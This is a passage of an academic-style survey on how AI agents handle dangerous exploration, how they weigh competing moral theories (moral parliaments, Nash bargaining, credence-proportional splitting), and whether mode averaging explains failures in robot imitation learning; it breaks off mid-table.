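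The result is slightly weaker for agents that are optimal only on average over time, because destruction may remain accessible to them on increasingly rare occasions. Cohen and colleagues put Thompson sampling in this group. Leike and colleagues had left open whether it belongs there, since they proved a different property, optimality in mean. But Cohen and colleagues also state that Thompson sampling keeps trying everything in the way their proof requires, even without the assumption about heaven.

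The theorem is a problem for any agent that explores this thoroughly, whether or not it commits to hypotheses. It also applies to two agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, which explore by looking for the most informative actions rather than by committing to a hypothesis. A Bayes-optimal agent can avoid the problem because it may decide that further exploration is not worth the risk, which Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable. But it may then never discover a better policy, as with the right-hand button.

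Their own agent, Mentee, averages values over its hypotheses when it acts on its own and leaves all exploration to a mentor, who could be a human. The more Mentee expects to learn from the mentor's actions, the more likely it is to hand over control. The probability that it hands over control goes to zero over time, and if its effective horizon stays bounded, it performs at least as well as the mentor in the long run. In a simple test environment with dangers and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing asymptotically optimal agents. Its performance guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality because Mentee may never find a good policy that the mentor doesn't try. Its safety also depends on a mentor who can be trusted to avoid the traps.

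## The case for voting and bargaining between moral theories

Averaging values over moral theories requires an exchange rate between them, and following only a favourite theory ignores the others, however much is at stake under them. Other procedures try to avoid both problems by treating the theories as parties to a negotiation. The agent imagines representatives for each theory, gives them influence in proportion to its credence in that theory, and does what they would agree to, without ever adding one theory's values to another's.

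### The moral parliament

Nick Bostrom's 2009 blog post about joint work with Toby Ord, *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, sketched an imaginary parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote. Bostrom imagined a person with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in total utilitarianism. The egoist delegates would win most votes, but the utilitarians could give up their influence on other issues to get their way on the one they care about most. The person might then live selfishly but donate part of their income to research on existential risks. Bostrom called the model a metaphor and admitted that it left a lot open.

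Newberry and Ord filled in some of the gaps in 2021. They favour *proportional chances voting*, in which each delegate casts one vote after a period of negotiation, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. To see why the negotiation matters, take an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, with the numbers multiplied by 100:

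| | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 100 | 0 |
| Option B | 0 | 100 |
| Hedge | 70 | 70 |

Suppose the agent's credence in theory 1 is 0.6. Without negotiation, 60 delegates vote for A and 40 for B, so the agent in effect chooses between them by a lottery with those odds. The lottery has an expected value of 60 under theory 1 and 40 under theory 2. The hedge is worth 70 under both, so all the delegates do better by agreeing to vote for it, which guarantees that it wins. This deal benefits both sides whenever the credence in theory 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7.

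The lottery gives the majority a reason to negotiate. Under ordinary majority voting, the 60 delegates could pass A alone and wouldn't need to offer the others anything. But a real lottery would sometimes select an option that almost nobody voted for. Newberry and Ord adopt Bostrom's way of avoiding this. The delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but the agent then takes the option with the most votes. Members of a real parliament would soon notice the pretence, but the agent can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know about it.

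But the pretence can have odd results. Suppose the credence in theory 1 is 0.8, so the lottery is worth 80 under theory 1 and 20 under theory 2. The delegates might agree that 60 of them will vote for the hedge and 40 for A. Both sides gain, because that deal is worth 82 under theory 1 and 42 under theory 2. The agent then takes the hedge, which has the most votes. But the delegates might instead agree on 45 votes for the hedge and 55 for A, which is also better than the lottery for both sides, and the agent would then take A. The model doesn't specify which deal they would make.

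Still, the parliament avoids some of the problems with the other approaches. Dividing utilitarianism into ten versions makes no difference if their delegates all vote the same way, so nobody has to decide which theories count as one. A theory also doesn't get extra delegates for having large numbers, but stakes have some influence, because delegates can trade votes on issues that matter little to them for votes on issues that matter a lot. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to order the lentil curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

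Newberry and Ord also argue that a parliament is better at finding compromises than value averaging. In the table, with even credences, value averaging selects the hedge only if one unit of value under theory 2 is worth between about 0.43 and 2.33 units under theory 1. If the hedge were worth 55 instead of 70, the range would shrink to between about 0.82 and 1.22. The parliament needs no exchange rate. Newberry and Ord add that some versions of it could also choose a compromise that value averaging would reject at any credences and any exchange rate, such as one worth 45 under both theories. But their own voting rule would not produce this compromise if the delegates value a lottery at its expected value. The lottery's two expected values always add up to 100, so at least one side would do better by refusing the deal.

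The main theoretical problem is that majority votes in a parliament can rank options in a circle, the same weakness that exposed My Favourite Option to the value pump. A parliament that decides one issue at a time can make a sequence of choices that is worse under every theory than some other sequence. It could avoid this by settling all of a person's future choices in a single session, but nobody could work out what it would decide. Newberry and Ord also concede that political theorists have not agreed on how an ideal parliament should work.

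Because a parliament's rules can be designed freely, the earlier procedures also count as parliaments of a kind. My Favourite Theory gives the largest party absolute power. My Favourite Option lets delegates approve as many options as they like but forbids deals. Under value averaging, the delegates give every option an honest score and the highest total wins. The question is therefore which rules a parliament should have, particularly what its delegates may trade, rather than whether to use one.

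### Nash bargaining between theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the open-ended negotiation with a formula from economics. In a *Nash bargaining problem*, named after the mathematician John Nash, several parties can all gain from an agreement but disagree about which agreement is best. If they fail to agree, they get the *disagreement point*. With moral theories as the parties, $d_i$ as the value of the disagreement point under theory $i$, and $p_i$ as the agent's credence in the theory, the agent chooses the option or lottery $a$ that maximises

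$$\prod_i\big(V_i(a)-d_i\big)^{p_i}.$$

The weighted Nash bargaining solution considers only options that are at least as good as the disagreement point under every theory. It raises the gain over that point under each theory to the power of the agent's credence in the theory, so gains under theories with higher credence count for more. The agent then chooses the option with the largest product of these terms. In the table above, let the disagreement point be 0 under both theories and the credence in theory 1 be 0.6. The hedge has a product of $70^{0.6}\times70^{0.4}=70$. The lottery that picks A with probability 0.6 has a product of $60^{0.6}\times40^{0.4}$, or about 51, so the agent takes the hedge.

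The formula also gives a definite answer where the parliament did not. At a credence of 0.8 in theory 1, the product is highest for a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the hedge and a one-third chance of A. This lottery is worth 80 under theory 1 and about 47 under theory 2.

Multiplication makes an exchange rate between theories unnecessary. If someone multiplies all of theory 2's numbers by 1,000, every option's product grows by the same factor, $1000^{p_2}$, and the ranking stays the same. A theory therefore cannot dominate the decision just because its numbers are large. Dividing a theory into versions doesn't change the ranking either, since $x^{0.3}x^{0.1}=x^{0.4}$. Sensitivity to scale was the most serious problem for value averaging, and sensitivity to how theories are divided was the most serious for My Favourite Theory.

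With only two options, however, differences in stakes have no effect on the formula's result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that if the disagreement point is the worst available value under each theory, the result is a lottery that selects each theory's favourite with probability equal to the credence in that theory. In the earlier choice about causing harm, the agent would cause it with probability 0.51, despite the lopsided stakes. Adding a third option, such as the hedge, can make stakes matter again, because the result can then depend on how much each theory loses by compromising.

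### The trouble with the disagreement point

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what will happen if the talks fail. Moral theories don't hold talks, so the agent has to choose the point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider the worst available value under each theory, the result of drawing a theory at random, and an outcome fixed from outside, such as doing nothing. The choice can matter a lot. At a credence of 0.8 in the example above, using the random draw as the disagreement point lowers the probability of the hedge from 67% to 36%.

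A poorly chosen disagreement point can let an unlikely theory decide everything. Suppose the only options are A and B, the credence in theory 2 is 0.01, and disagreement would be worth −100,000 under theory 1 and 0 under theory 2. The agent then chooses B with certainty, because theory 1's representative would lose so much if bargaining failed that theory 2's representative can demand everything. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that the method resists domination by improbable theories better than value averaging does, but is not immune.

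Options that nobody would choose can also affect the disagreement point. In another of their examples, Abdullah is awarding a grant and is torn between two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans:

| | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
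| Injecting rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose he gives the two theories equal credence and uses each theory's worst available value to set the disagreement point. Without the rat experiment as an option, the point is (10, 0), and the best choice is to eradicate the disease. With it, the point falls to (−50, 0). Cash then has gains of 60 and 10, and eradication has gains of 65 and 9. Multiplying the gains gives 600 for cash and 585 for eradication, so cash becomes the best choice. Adding the rat experiment changes the decision even though it is far worse than eradication under both theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst values only among options that no other option dominates, which keeps the point at (10, 0). They add that a defender of variance normalisation could make the same change, so bargaining has no advantage here.

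They consider two other costs more serious. The first is that the result depends on how the agent divides up its choices, which they call the *problem of small worlds*. Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and also whether to donate a million dollars to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between total utilitarianism and common-sense morality:

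| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, donate to reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, donate to reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, donate to the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, donate to the homeless | −10 | 10 |

If she treats this as one choice, bargaining leads her to let the two die and donate to reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 under both theories. This plan follows each theory on the issue that matters more under that theory. If she treats it as two choices, each has only two options, so she tosses a coin for each. All four combinations are then equally likely, and the expected value is 0 under both theories. Bargaining is meant to find compromises, but here it produces a plan that is worse under both theories than one she could have chosen. If these numbers are on a common scale, value averaging selects the better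 combination either way.

The second cost is that the agent is cautious about which theory is true but not, in the same way, about the facts. Maximising the product is equivalent to maximising $\sum_i p_i\log(V_i(a)-d_i)$, and because the logarithm flattens out, large gains under one theory don't make up for small gains under another. But each $V_i(a)$ is already an expected value over the facts, so the formula doesn't add the same caution about them. Suppose James is dividing a donation between poverty relief and animal welfare, and that value is proportional to money spent. The formula may rank splitting the donation highest, but it ranks tossing a suitably weighted coin for the whole sum just as highly. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would be equally happy with the coin. In 2019 they tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one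 version of value averaging, and they thought the best reason to disagree was the worry that improbable theories could dominate an average.

### Splitting money in proportion to credence

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, start from the intuition that donors who are unsure which moral theory is right should split their donations. In their example, Jane wants to give away her fortune. Under one theory she should pay for deworming pills for children in distant countries, and under another she should support soup kitchens near her home. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide the money in proportion to her credence in each theory. They point out that Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, allocates money among worldviews in a roughly similar way.

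Value averaging hardly ever recommends this. In their numerical version, Jane has a credence of 0.6 in the theory that favours deworming, and each theory values a dollar spent on its own cause five times as highly as a dollar spent on the other:

| | Deworming theory (0.6) | Soup kitchen theory (0.4) | Credence-weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to deworming | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| 60% to deworming, 40% to soup kitchens | 340 | 260 | 308 |

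If the theories share a scale, the split lowers Jane's expected value by 32 points but raises the value under the soup kitchen theory from 100 to 260. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether moral uncertainty is more like a gamble, in which only the expected total matters, or more like a dispute, in which each side has a claim to something. Kaczmarek and colleagues take the second view, arguing that theories may not share a scale, whereas the results of an ordinary gamble usually do.

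But a fixed split can be self-defeating. In another of their cases, Jane is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, which favours creating happy people, and anti-natalism, which condemns creating anyone. She can fund a fertility programme, a contraception programme or mosquito nets. Spending everything on fertility is worth 10 under utilitarianism and −10 under anti-natalism, and spending everything on contraception is worth the reverse. If she splits her money evenly between the two, the programmes cancel out and the result is worth 0 under both theories, whereas spending it all on nets would be worth 3 under both.

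Giving each theory's representative half the money would not help if they acted separately, because each does 3.5 points better by funding its own programme than by buying nets, whatever the other does. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore allow the representatives to make binding contracts. Under their procedure, *Moral Marketplace Theory*, each representative owns a share of the money, and the proportional split is what happens if they make no deal. If a deal would benefit both, Nash's formula determines its terms. Here they put all the money into nets. The procedure also gives a rationale for the disagreement point, which now follows from who owns the money.

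The ownership rule also limits how much a demanding theory can require. Suppose George is fairly confident in common-sense morality, which allows him to spend his savings on a car, but has some credence in Singer's view that he should give them away. The common-sense representative is indifferent between the two uses and does not need to make a deal. George may therefore donate only the share matching his credence in Singer's view, though he may also donate everything.

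For choices that can't be divided, Kaczmarek and colleagues give the representatives lottery tickets instead of money. If someone has a credence of 0.1 that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two people, and 0.9 that they should not, the representatives have nothing to trade and the man has a one-in-ten chance of being pushed. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The paper also offers a second version, in which the agent takes whichever option has the highest probability after bargaining, and so does not push the man.

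In reply to the problem of small worlds, they suggest that an agent's options are all the plans it can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily decide on any of the four combinations, so she should treat them as one choice. That deals with Jenny's case, but not with one in which the second choice arrives unexpectedly a year later, after she has tossed a coin for the first. Kaczmarek and colleagues also quote the 2024 version of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper, in which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining is neither obviously better nor clearly worse than value averaging, a milder verdict than the one they gave in 2019.

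### Projects that need the whole budget

Splitting money between two projects can waste it even when the projects don't interfere with each other. Suppose an agent has 100 units of money and equal credence in two theories. Each theory values only one of the projects, which is worth 100 points if it gets all 100 units and nothing if it gets only 50, like a bridge that is useless when half-built.

| Plan | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
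|---|---|---|
| Split the money evenly | 0 | 0 |
| Fund project 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Fund project 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Toss a fair coin for all the money | 50 expected | 50 expected |

Splitting the budget evenly fails in the same way as steering into the tree. The split is the mean of two allocations that each work, but it achieves nothing under either theory. The coin toss is better under both. Funding only project 1 is better than the split under theory 1 and no worse under theory 2, so committing even to the wrong theory would be no worse than splitting.

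If the agent expects a second budget of the same size, the theories can take turns. One project gets the first 100 units and the other gets the next 100, so each theory receives 100 of the 200 points it could have had from two budgets. In the marketplace, one representative would lend the other 50 units and get them back later. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, theory 1 could take three turns out of every five. The coin toss needs only one budget, but it may leave one theory with nothing. Taking turns avoids that risk, but it works only if the second project can wait and the agent keeps its promise.

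Moral Marketplace Theory can handle this case, but only if the agent describes it correctly. Suppose the credences are 0.9 and 0.1. If the representatives own money, they have 90 units and 10 units, and neither can fund a project alone, so both get nothing if they disagree. The symmetric version of Nash's formula, which Kaczmarek and colleagues use, then gives each project an even chance despite the difference in credence. If the representatives hold lottery tickets instead, the chances are 90% and 10%. Kaczmarek and colleagues would probably use tickets here, because they count options by their value under each theory, and by that standard the choice has only three possible outcomes.

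Whether splitting does harm depends on how value grows with spending. If each project is worth 100 points when fully funded, the possibilities include:

| Value of a project | Each theory's value from an even split | Expected value from a fair coin |
|---|---|---|
| Zero until fully funded | 0 | 50 |
| Grows with the square of the money | 25 | 50 |
| Proportional to the money | 50 | 50 |
| Grows with the square root of the money | about 71 | 50 |

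This is the concavity condition for safe averaging, applied to budgets. When returns are proportional, the split has the same expected value under each theory as the coin, without the risk. When returns diminish, the split is better than the coin under both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider proportional returns realistic for Jane, because her fortune is small compared with what the world already spends on such causes. One more donation to a charity that distributes mosquito nets probably buys nets at about the usual price. That assumption would be poor for a donor who has to found a new organisation. Splitting also requires that the projects don't undo each other, which is why it works for deworming and soup kitchens but not for fertility and contraception.

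### Early experiments with trained agents

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, ran an early software test of these ideas. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Their agents moved around small grids based on the trolley problem. A runaway trolley heads for $X$ people, where $X$ varies from 1 to 10. An agent that reaches a switch in time can divert the trolley onto another track, where it hits one bystander. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while deontology counts only harm that the agent causes.

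In the first method, *Nash voting*, each theory has its own neural network, which receives a fixed budget of votes for the whole episode. At each step the networks spend votes for or against the actions, the system multiplies each network's votes by the credence in its theory, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. The method is named after the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy, and does not use the Nash bargaining product.

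In the basic trolley problem, the theory with the higher credence always won, whether the trolley threatened two people or ten. Each network had only one decision to influence, so it used all its votes on it, however little was at stake. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the networks had no information about how many people the second would involve, they sometimes saved votes for it, and the number of people began to affect the outcome.

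A second grid offered a compromise. The agent could also push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, and the switch now diverted it towards two people:

| | Utilitarianism | Deontology |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Throw the switch | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −X | 0 |

With many people on the main track and similar credences, throwing the switch seems a sensible compromise. Apart from minor artefacts of training, Nash voting never chose it, because the network whose theory had more credence could always outvote the other and get its first choice. Some compromises appeared when Ecoffet and Lehman trained the networks against opponents whose theory varied between episodes, so they could no longer plan their votes against a known rival.

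This result is weaker evidence against moral parliaments than it may seem. The networks competed for control but could not make binding deals, so the experiment resembles a parliament without negotiation. It also lacked the lottery that is supposed to make a majority want to compromise. Ecoffet and Lehman considered choosing a theory at random but rejected it, partly because an agent that keeps drawing theories will eventually act on an improbable one that favours a disastrous action. Thompson sampling is dangerous near traps for the same reason.

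Ecoffet and Lehman's second method applies variance normalisation to each theory's estimates of long-term value. They called it *variance voting*, but it amounts to value averaging with an artificial common scale. It chose the switch when the credences were similar, and did so more often as the number of people on the main track rose. It was also sensitive to stakes in the basic problem, which has only two outcomes. Normalising each choice separately would have made every preference there equally strong, but they divided by a typical spread of values across all the situations the agent encountered, so a decision with unusually high stakes still stood out.

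The method had trouble with irrelevant options. In another grid, the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" event, worth −300 under utilitarianism and −10 under deontology. No agent ever chose it, but adding it often changed the decision from throwing the switch to doing nothing.

A simplified calculation shows how large the effect can be. It treats the basic trolley problem as a single choice, with equal credences and $X$ spread evenly between 1 and 10. Throwing the switch is worth −1 under both theories, while doing nothing is worth −X under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology. The typical spread of values is about 2.6 under utilitarianism and 0.5 under deontology, so the agent throws the switch if $X$ is above about 6. Adding doomsday raises the spreads to about 140 and 4.5. This shrinks the utilitarian preference for saving people on the track far more than the deontological preference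 for doing nothing, and the agent would now throw the switch only if more than 32 people were on the track.

The doomsday option did not affect Nash voting in the same test. The option is clearly dominated, so removing it in advance would have solved the problem here, but Ecoffet and Lehman saw no obvious way to do this in more complex cases. Their evidence is qualitative. They trained each variant once, on very small grids, and Nash voting was often unstable. They concluded that designers must choose between competing flaws.

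### Later work on agents and language models

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) treats moral theories like members of a society whose welfare the agent must combine, and proposes methods that prevent theories with low credence and high stakes from determining the agent's choice. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) combines models built on different ethical theories and discusses expected choiceworthiness as a way to do so.

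Szabo and Modgil (2026), in *Accounting for Context*, question whether an agent should use the same credences for every action. Their example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. It can save either a patient in one room or a stock of insulin in another. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which the robot cannot predict well. Szabo and Modgil would therefore give utilitarianism less weight when the robot evaluates saving the insulin than when it evaluates saving the patient.

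When the weight on each theory varies by option, many methods of combining theories, including value averaging, can choose an option that is worse under every theory. Suppose a robot can save either the insulin or the patient. Saving the insulin is worth 10 under utilitarianism and 2 under deontology, while saving the patient is worth 9 and 1. If the weight on utilitarianism is 0.1 for the insulin and 0.5 for the patient, with the rest on deontology, the insulin scores 2.8 and the patient scores 5. The robot therefore saves the patient, although saving the insulin is worth more under both theories.

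Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it need not be a mistake. In this example, however, the reversal depends on an arbitrary choice of zero. Subtracting 8 from both utilitarian values doesn't change the theory's preferences, but the insulin then scores 2 and the patient 1. A robot that distrusts its forecast might do better to keep its credences in the theories fixed and lower the expected value of the insulin.

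In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the "best compromise" among three health policies that affected three groups differently. One policy might give the groups benefits of 1, 101 and 101, which has a larger sum, while another gave 51 to each, which has a larger product. When choosing by sum and choosing by product led to different policies, participants who saw only the numbers chose the one with the larger product in 116 of 216 answers and the one with the larger sum in 37. The language model GPT-4 favoured the larger product even more strongly. But in one set of cases where the two rules agreed, it mostly chose the policy they agreed on no more often than chance, so it probably wasn't applying either rule consistently. These compromises were between groups of people, but Moore and colleagues suggest using the same method to study how one person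 weighs several moral theories.

In *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked several language models how acceptable about 42,500 everyday dilemmas were under each of five moral theories. They pooled the answers, giving more weight to models that seemed more reliable. This produces one consensus for utilitarianism, another for deontology and so on, but doesn't settle what to do when those verdicts conflict. *MET* (2026) prompts the model to select what suits the situation from a list of ways to handle moral uncertainty. The list includes following the most defensible framework, maximising expected value and choosing the least harmful outcome, but not bargaining.

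In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), language models discuss a moral case for up to four rounds and stop as soon as they reach the same verdict. As the title indicates, the rules of the exchange affect the outcome, which is also true of moral parliaments. But such debates work by changing the participants' minds, whereas delegates in a moral parliament never change their views and reach agreement only by trading what matters less to them for what matters more.

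## Whether averaging is what makes imitation learning fail

Behaviour cloning offers a fairly direct way to measure how much harm averaging does in practice, because we can observe whether a robot completes its task, whereas no experiment can show whether a moral compromise was right. Robotics researchers long treated mode averaging as a main weakness of policies trained by regression and built increasingly elaborate alternatives to avoid it. Two recent studies compared some of these alternatives with plain regression, and their results seem at first to conflict on whether averaging was ever the problem.

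### Why squared error produces the mean

Let $o$ be what the robot observes, $a$ the action a demonstrator took, and $\pi(o)$ the action the policy outputs. Regression chooses the policy with the smallest expected squared error. If $m(o)$ is the mean of the demonstrated actions at observation $o$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(a-\pi(o))^2\mid o\big]=\big(\pi(o)-m(o)\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(a\mid o).$$

The difference $a-\pi(o)$ equals $(a-m(o))+(m(o)-\pi(o))$. When we square this and average over $a$ for a given $o$, the cross term vanishes because $a-m(o)$ averages to zero. This leaves the variance of $a$ plus $(m(o)-\pi(o))^2$. The variance does not depend on the policy, so the average squared error is smallest when $\pi(o)=m(o)$. If an action has several components, the same holds for each one.

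Suppose a tree stands at 0, and half the demonstrators pass it at −1 and half at +1. A policy that steers to the mean hits the tree and has an expected squared error of 1. A policy that always passes on the right has a squared error of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. Minimizing squared error therefore leads to the crash. More data and a bigger network would not help, since they only bring the policy closer to the mean.

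However, $m(o)$ is the mean at one observation. If drivers who start slightly left of centre always pass on the left, and the others always on the right, then the mean at each starting point is an action somebody demonstrated. Regression can then learn to pass safely, as long as the policy can change its output sharply between similar observations.

Some researchers minimise absolute error instead, which makes the policy output the median. If 60% of demonstrators pass on the left, the median is −1 and the vehicle is safe. With an even split, every position from −1 to +1 has the same expected error of 1, so minimising that error doesn't rule out hitting the trunk.

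### Covering every mode or settling on one

Squared error is a special case of *maximum likelihood*, in which the policy outputs a probability distribution and training makes the demonstrated actions as probable as possible. As Shafiullah, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *Behavior Transformers*, point out, the two objectives coincide if the distribution is a single bell curve of fixed width. With unlimited data, maximum likelihood is also equivalent to minimising the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* from the demonstrators' distribution $p$ to the policy's distribution $q$:

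$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}\,da.$$

This "forward" divergence is large if the policy gives little probability to something the demonstrators often do, so minimising it favours covering every mode. The "reverse" divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, swaps the two distributions. It is large if the policy often does something the demonstrators hardly ever do, so minimising it favours settling on one mode.

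For example, let the demonstrations form two equally common bell curves, centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The policy can output only one bell curve. The divergences are as follows, with lower numbers being better:

| Policy's bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, standard deviation 0.1 | 49.3 | 42.7 |
| Centre +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.7 |
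| Centre 0, standard deviation 1.005 | 1.6 | 18.2 |

If the width is fixed at 0.1, a curve centred on the trunk has a lower forward divergence than one centred on the right-hand side. If training can also adjust the width, the wide curve in the last row has the lowest forward divergence. A robot that samples its actions from that curve hits the trunk about 38% of the time, and one that always takes the action at the curve's centre hits it every time. The reverse divergence is far lower for the curve at +1. The remaining 0.7 (the logarithm of 2) is there because that curve leaves out everyone who went left.

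Mode averaging arises when a designer combines the forward divergence, which favours covering every mode, with a policy that can represent only one. The forward divergence is not harmful in itself, because a policy that can represent both modes could match $p$ exactly, and the forward and reverse divergences would then both be zero.

The reverse divergence is harder to minimise because it requires $p(a)$ for actions the policy proposes, and a dataset contains only the actions demonstrators took. In *ABC*, Hudson, Durugkar and colleagues (2022) avoid this problem by training a second network to distinguish demonstrated actions from others and training the policy to get high scores from it. They describe the method as mode-seeking but leave its exact relation to the reverse divergence for later analysis.

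In Hudson and colleagues' simplest test, only actions near −1 or +1 earn a reward, and the demonstrations cluster around both. Their method outputs one of the two modes, while ordinary cloning outputs −0.07, which earns practically nothing. In a second test, an agent starts in one corner of a square and can head for either of two other corners, and the episode ends if it enters a forbidden area in the middle. Cloning scored 758 when all the demonstrations went to one target and 779 when they went to the other. When the researchers combined the two datasets, cloning scored 0.22 and their method scored 758.

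A third test shows that the mean can be a bad action even when there is only one mode. Hudson and colleagues took 200 good demonstrations of a simulated hopping robot and added 100 trajectories of random movements, which shift the mean action but leave the most common one unchanged. Ordinary cloning's score fell from 631 to 10, while the mode-seeking method's score fell only from 622 to 527.

### Four remedies

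A *mixture density network* (1994) outputs several weighted bell curves, so it can place one on each side of the tree. Florence and colleagues introduced *implicit behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to score combinations of observation and action. The robot then searches for an action with a good score. Going left and going right can both score well while heading for the trunk scores badly, but the search takes time whenever the robot acts.

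*Behavior Transformers* sort the demonstrated actions into clusters. The policy predicts a probability for each cluster, samples one from these probabilities, and adds a small correction to the cluster's centre. In training, each demonstration changes only its own cluster's correction, so demonstrations of left turns never pull the right turn towards the middle.

*Diffusion policies*, which Chi and colleagues introduced in 2023, turn random noise into an action in several steps. In training, the network receives a demonstrated action with noise added and learns to predict the noise. *Flow policies* are similar but learn the velocity at which to move from noise to an action. Both usually minimise a squared error, so each step still relies on a mean. But the network calculates this mean given the partly formed action, and once that action is closer to −1 than to +1, nearly all the demonstrations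 it could have come from are left turns. Different starting noise can therefore lead to different modes.

Early comparisons seemed to confirm that regression failed because of averaging. In a simulated kitchen where people had completed tasks in varying orders, Shafiullah and colleagues found that a regression policy never finished a task, while their method, Behavior Transformers, finished at least four in 44% of attempts. When a robot had to push two blocks into two squares in any order, regression often reached the first block but never the second, while Behavior Transformers succeeded 71% of the time. Shafiullah and colleagues also report that some competing methods kept switching between modes, so a policy that can represent several modes can still fail if it does not stay with one.

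One of their results did not fit this pattern. In a driving simulator, the demonstrators went around a building in two distinct ways, yet regression succeeded 98% of the time, as often as Behavior Transformers. This may be because networks do not always learn the mean. Machado and Antonelo (2026) note in *Diffusion-2BC* that a finite network trained on squared error may settle on one mode instead.

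The two policies also differed in architecture. The regression policy was a simple multilayer network and Behavior Transformers used a transformer, so the difference in success could have come from the architecture as well as from how each policy handled modes.

### Parity on most benchmarks

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, compared regression and flow policies on 28 common benchmarks, using the same networks for both. To turn a flow network into a regression policy, they replaced its noise input with zeros and trained it to output the action in one step.

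When both kinds of policy used the same architecture, they performed about equally well on most benchmarks. In the same kitchen environment, regression policies now finished all four tasks in 92 to 98% of attempts at their best checkpoints. Flow was more than 5% better on only a handful of benchmarks, mainly ones that demand high precision, such as *Tool-Hang*, where the robot has to position a tool very exactly. Architecture usually mattered much more than the choice between flow and regression.

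Pan and colleagues then tested whether flow's remaining advantage came from representing several modes. In *Push-T*, a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target and can sometimes go around either side of the block. When they drew many actions from a flow policy at one of these symmetric positions, all the trajectories went to the same side. Actions drawn at ambiguous moments in the kitchen and Tool-Hang tasks did not form separate clusters either.

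They also had the robot execute the mean of 64 sampled actions. If the samples had come from both sides of an obstacle, this should have been disastrous, but it made little difference to the success rates:

| Action the robot executed | Push-T | Kitchen | Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 97% | 99% | 80% |
| Sample with starting noise set to zero | 97% | 99% | 78% |
| Mean of 64 samples | 95% | 97% | 76% |

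These results show that the trained flow policies had no widely separated modes. They are weaker evidence that the demonstrations had none, because a flow policy that had collapsed to one of two demonstrated modes would also have passed both tests.

In another experiment, Pan and colleagues collected new Tool-Hang demonstrations from a trained flow policy with its starting noise set to zero, so that it always took the same action in the same situation. Flow had succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58% when trained on the original human data, compared with 72% and 64% on the new data. Several modes in the data therefore cannot explain the remaining gap of 8 points.

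But the lead on the human data had been 20 points, so more than half of it disappeared. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the original data may have had some hidden multimodality. The new demonstrations also differed in other ways, such as lacking human hesitation, so the experiment cannot show how much of the change came from removing modes.

Results with absolute error also hint that predicting the mean hurt regression. Pan and colleagues found that absolute error generally worked better than squared error, and they suggest that the median is closer to what the expert does. On Tool-Hang, switching to absolute error raised regression's average success from 37% to 65% with one architecture and from 25% to 33% with another, but lowered it from 59% to 55% with the third. Regression still did worse than flow with all three.

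Adding variation to the demonstrations did not increase flow's lead. Pan and colleagues added noise and occasional pauses to a policy, partly to create several modes, and collected Tool-Hang data from it. Averaged over the three architectures, flow led by 11 percentage points on these data, compared with 15 on clean data from a policy and 29 on human demonstrations. If flow's advantage came mostly from handling several modes, the noisy data should have made it larger.

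Pan and colleagues think regression works because the data are sparse. An observation may be dozens of numbers or a whole image, and a dataset may hold only a few hundred demonstrations, so the data rarely contain different actions for nearly the same observation. Regression can therefore fit demonstrations that differ by switching quickly from one action to another as the observation changes. Consistent with this, their regression policies completed the kitchen tasks in about as many different orders as their flow policies did, even though a regression policy always gives the same action for the same observation.

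### Where flow's advantage comes from

To find out what does give flow its advantage, Pan and colleagues separated three features. A flow policy learns a whole distribution of actions, it trains with added noise, and it computes its action in several steps, each with its own training target. They built simpler policies that had only some of these features and tested them on Tool-Hang with one architecture:

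| Policy | Noise in training | Several steps | Learns a distribution | Average success |
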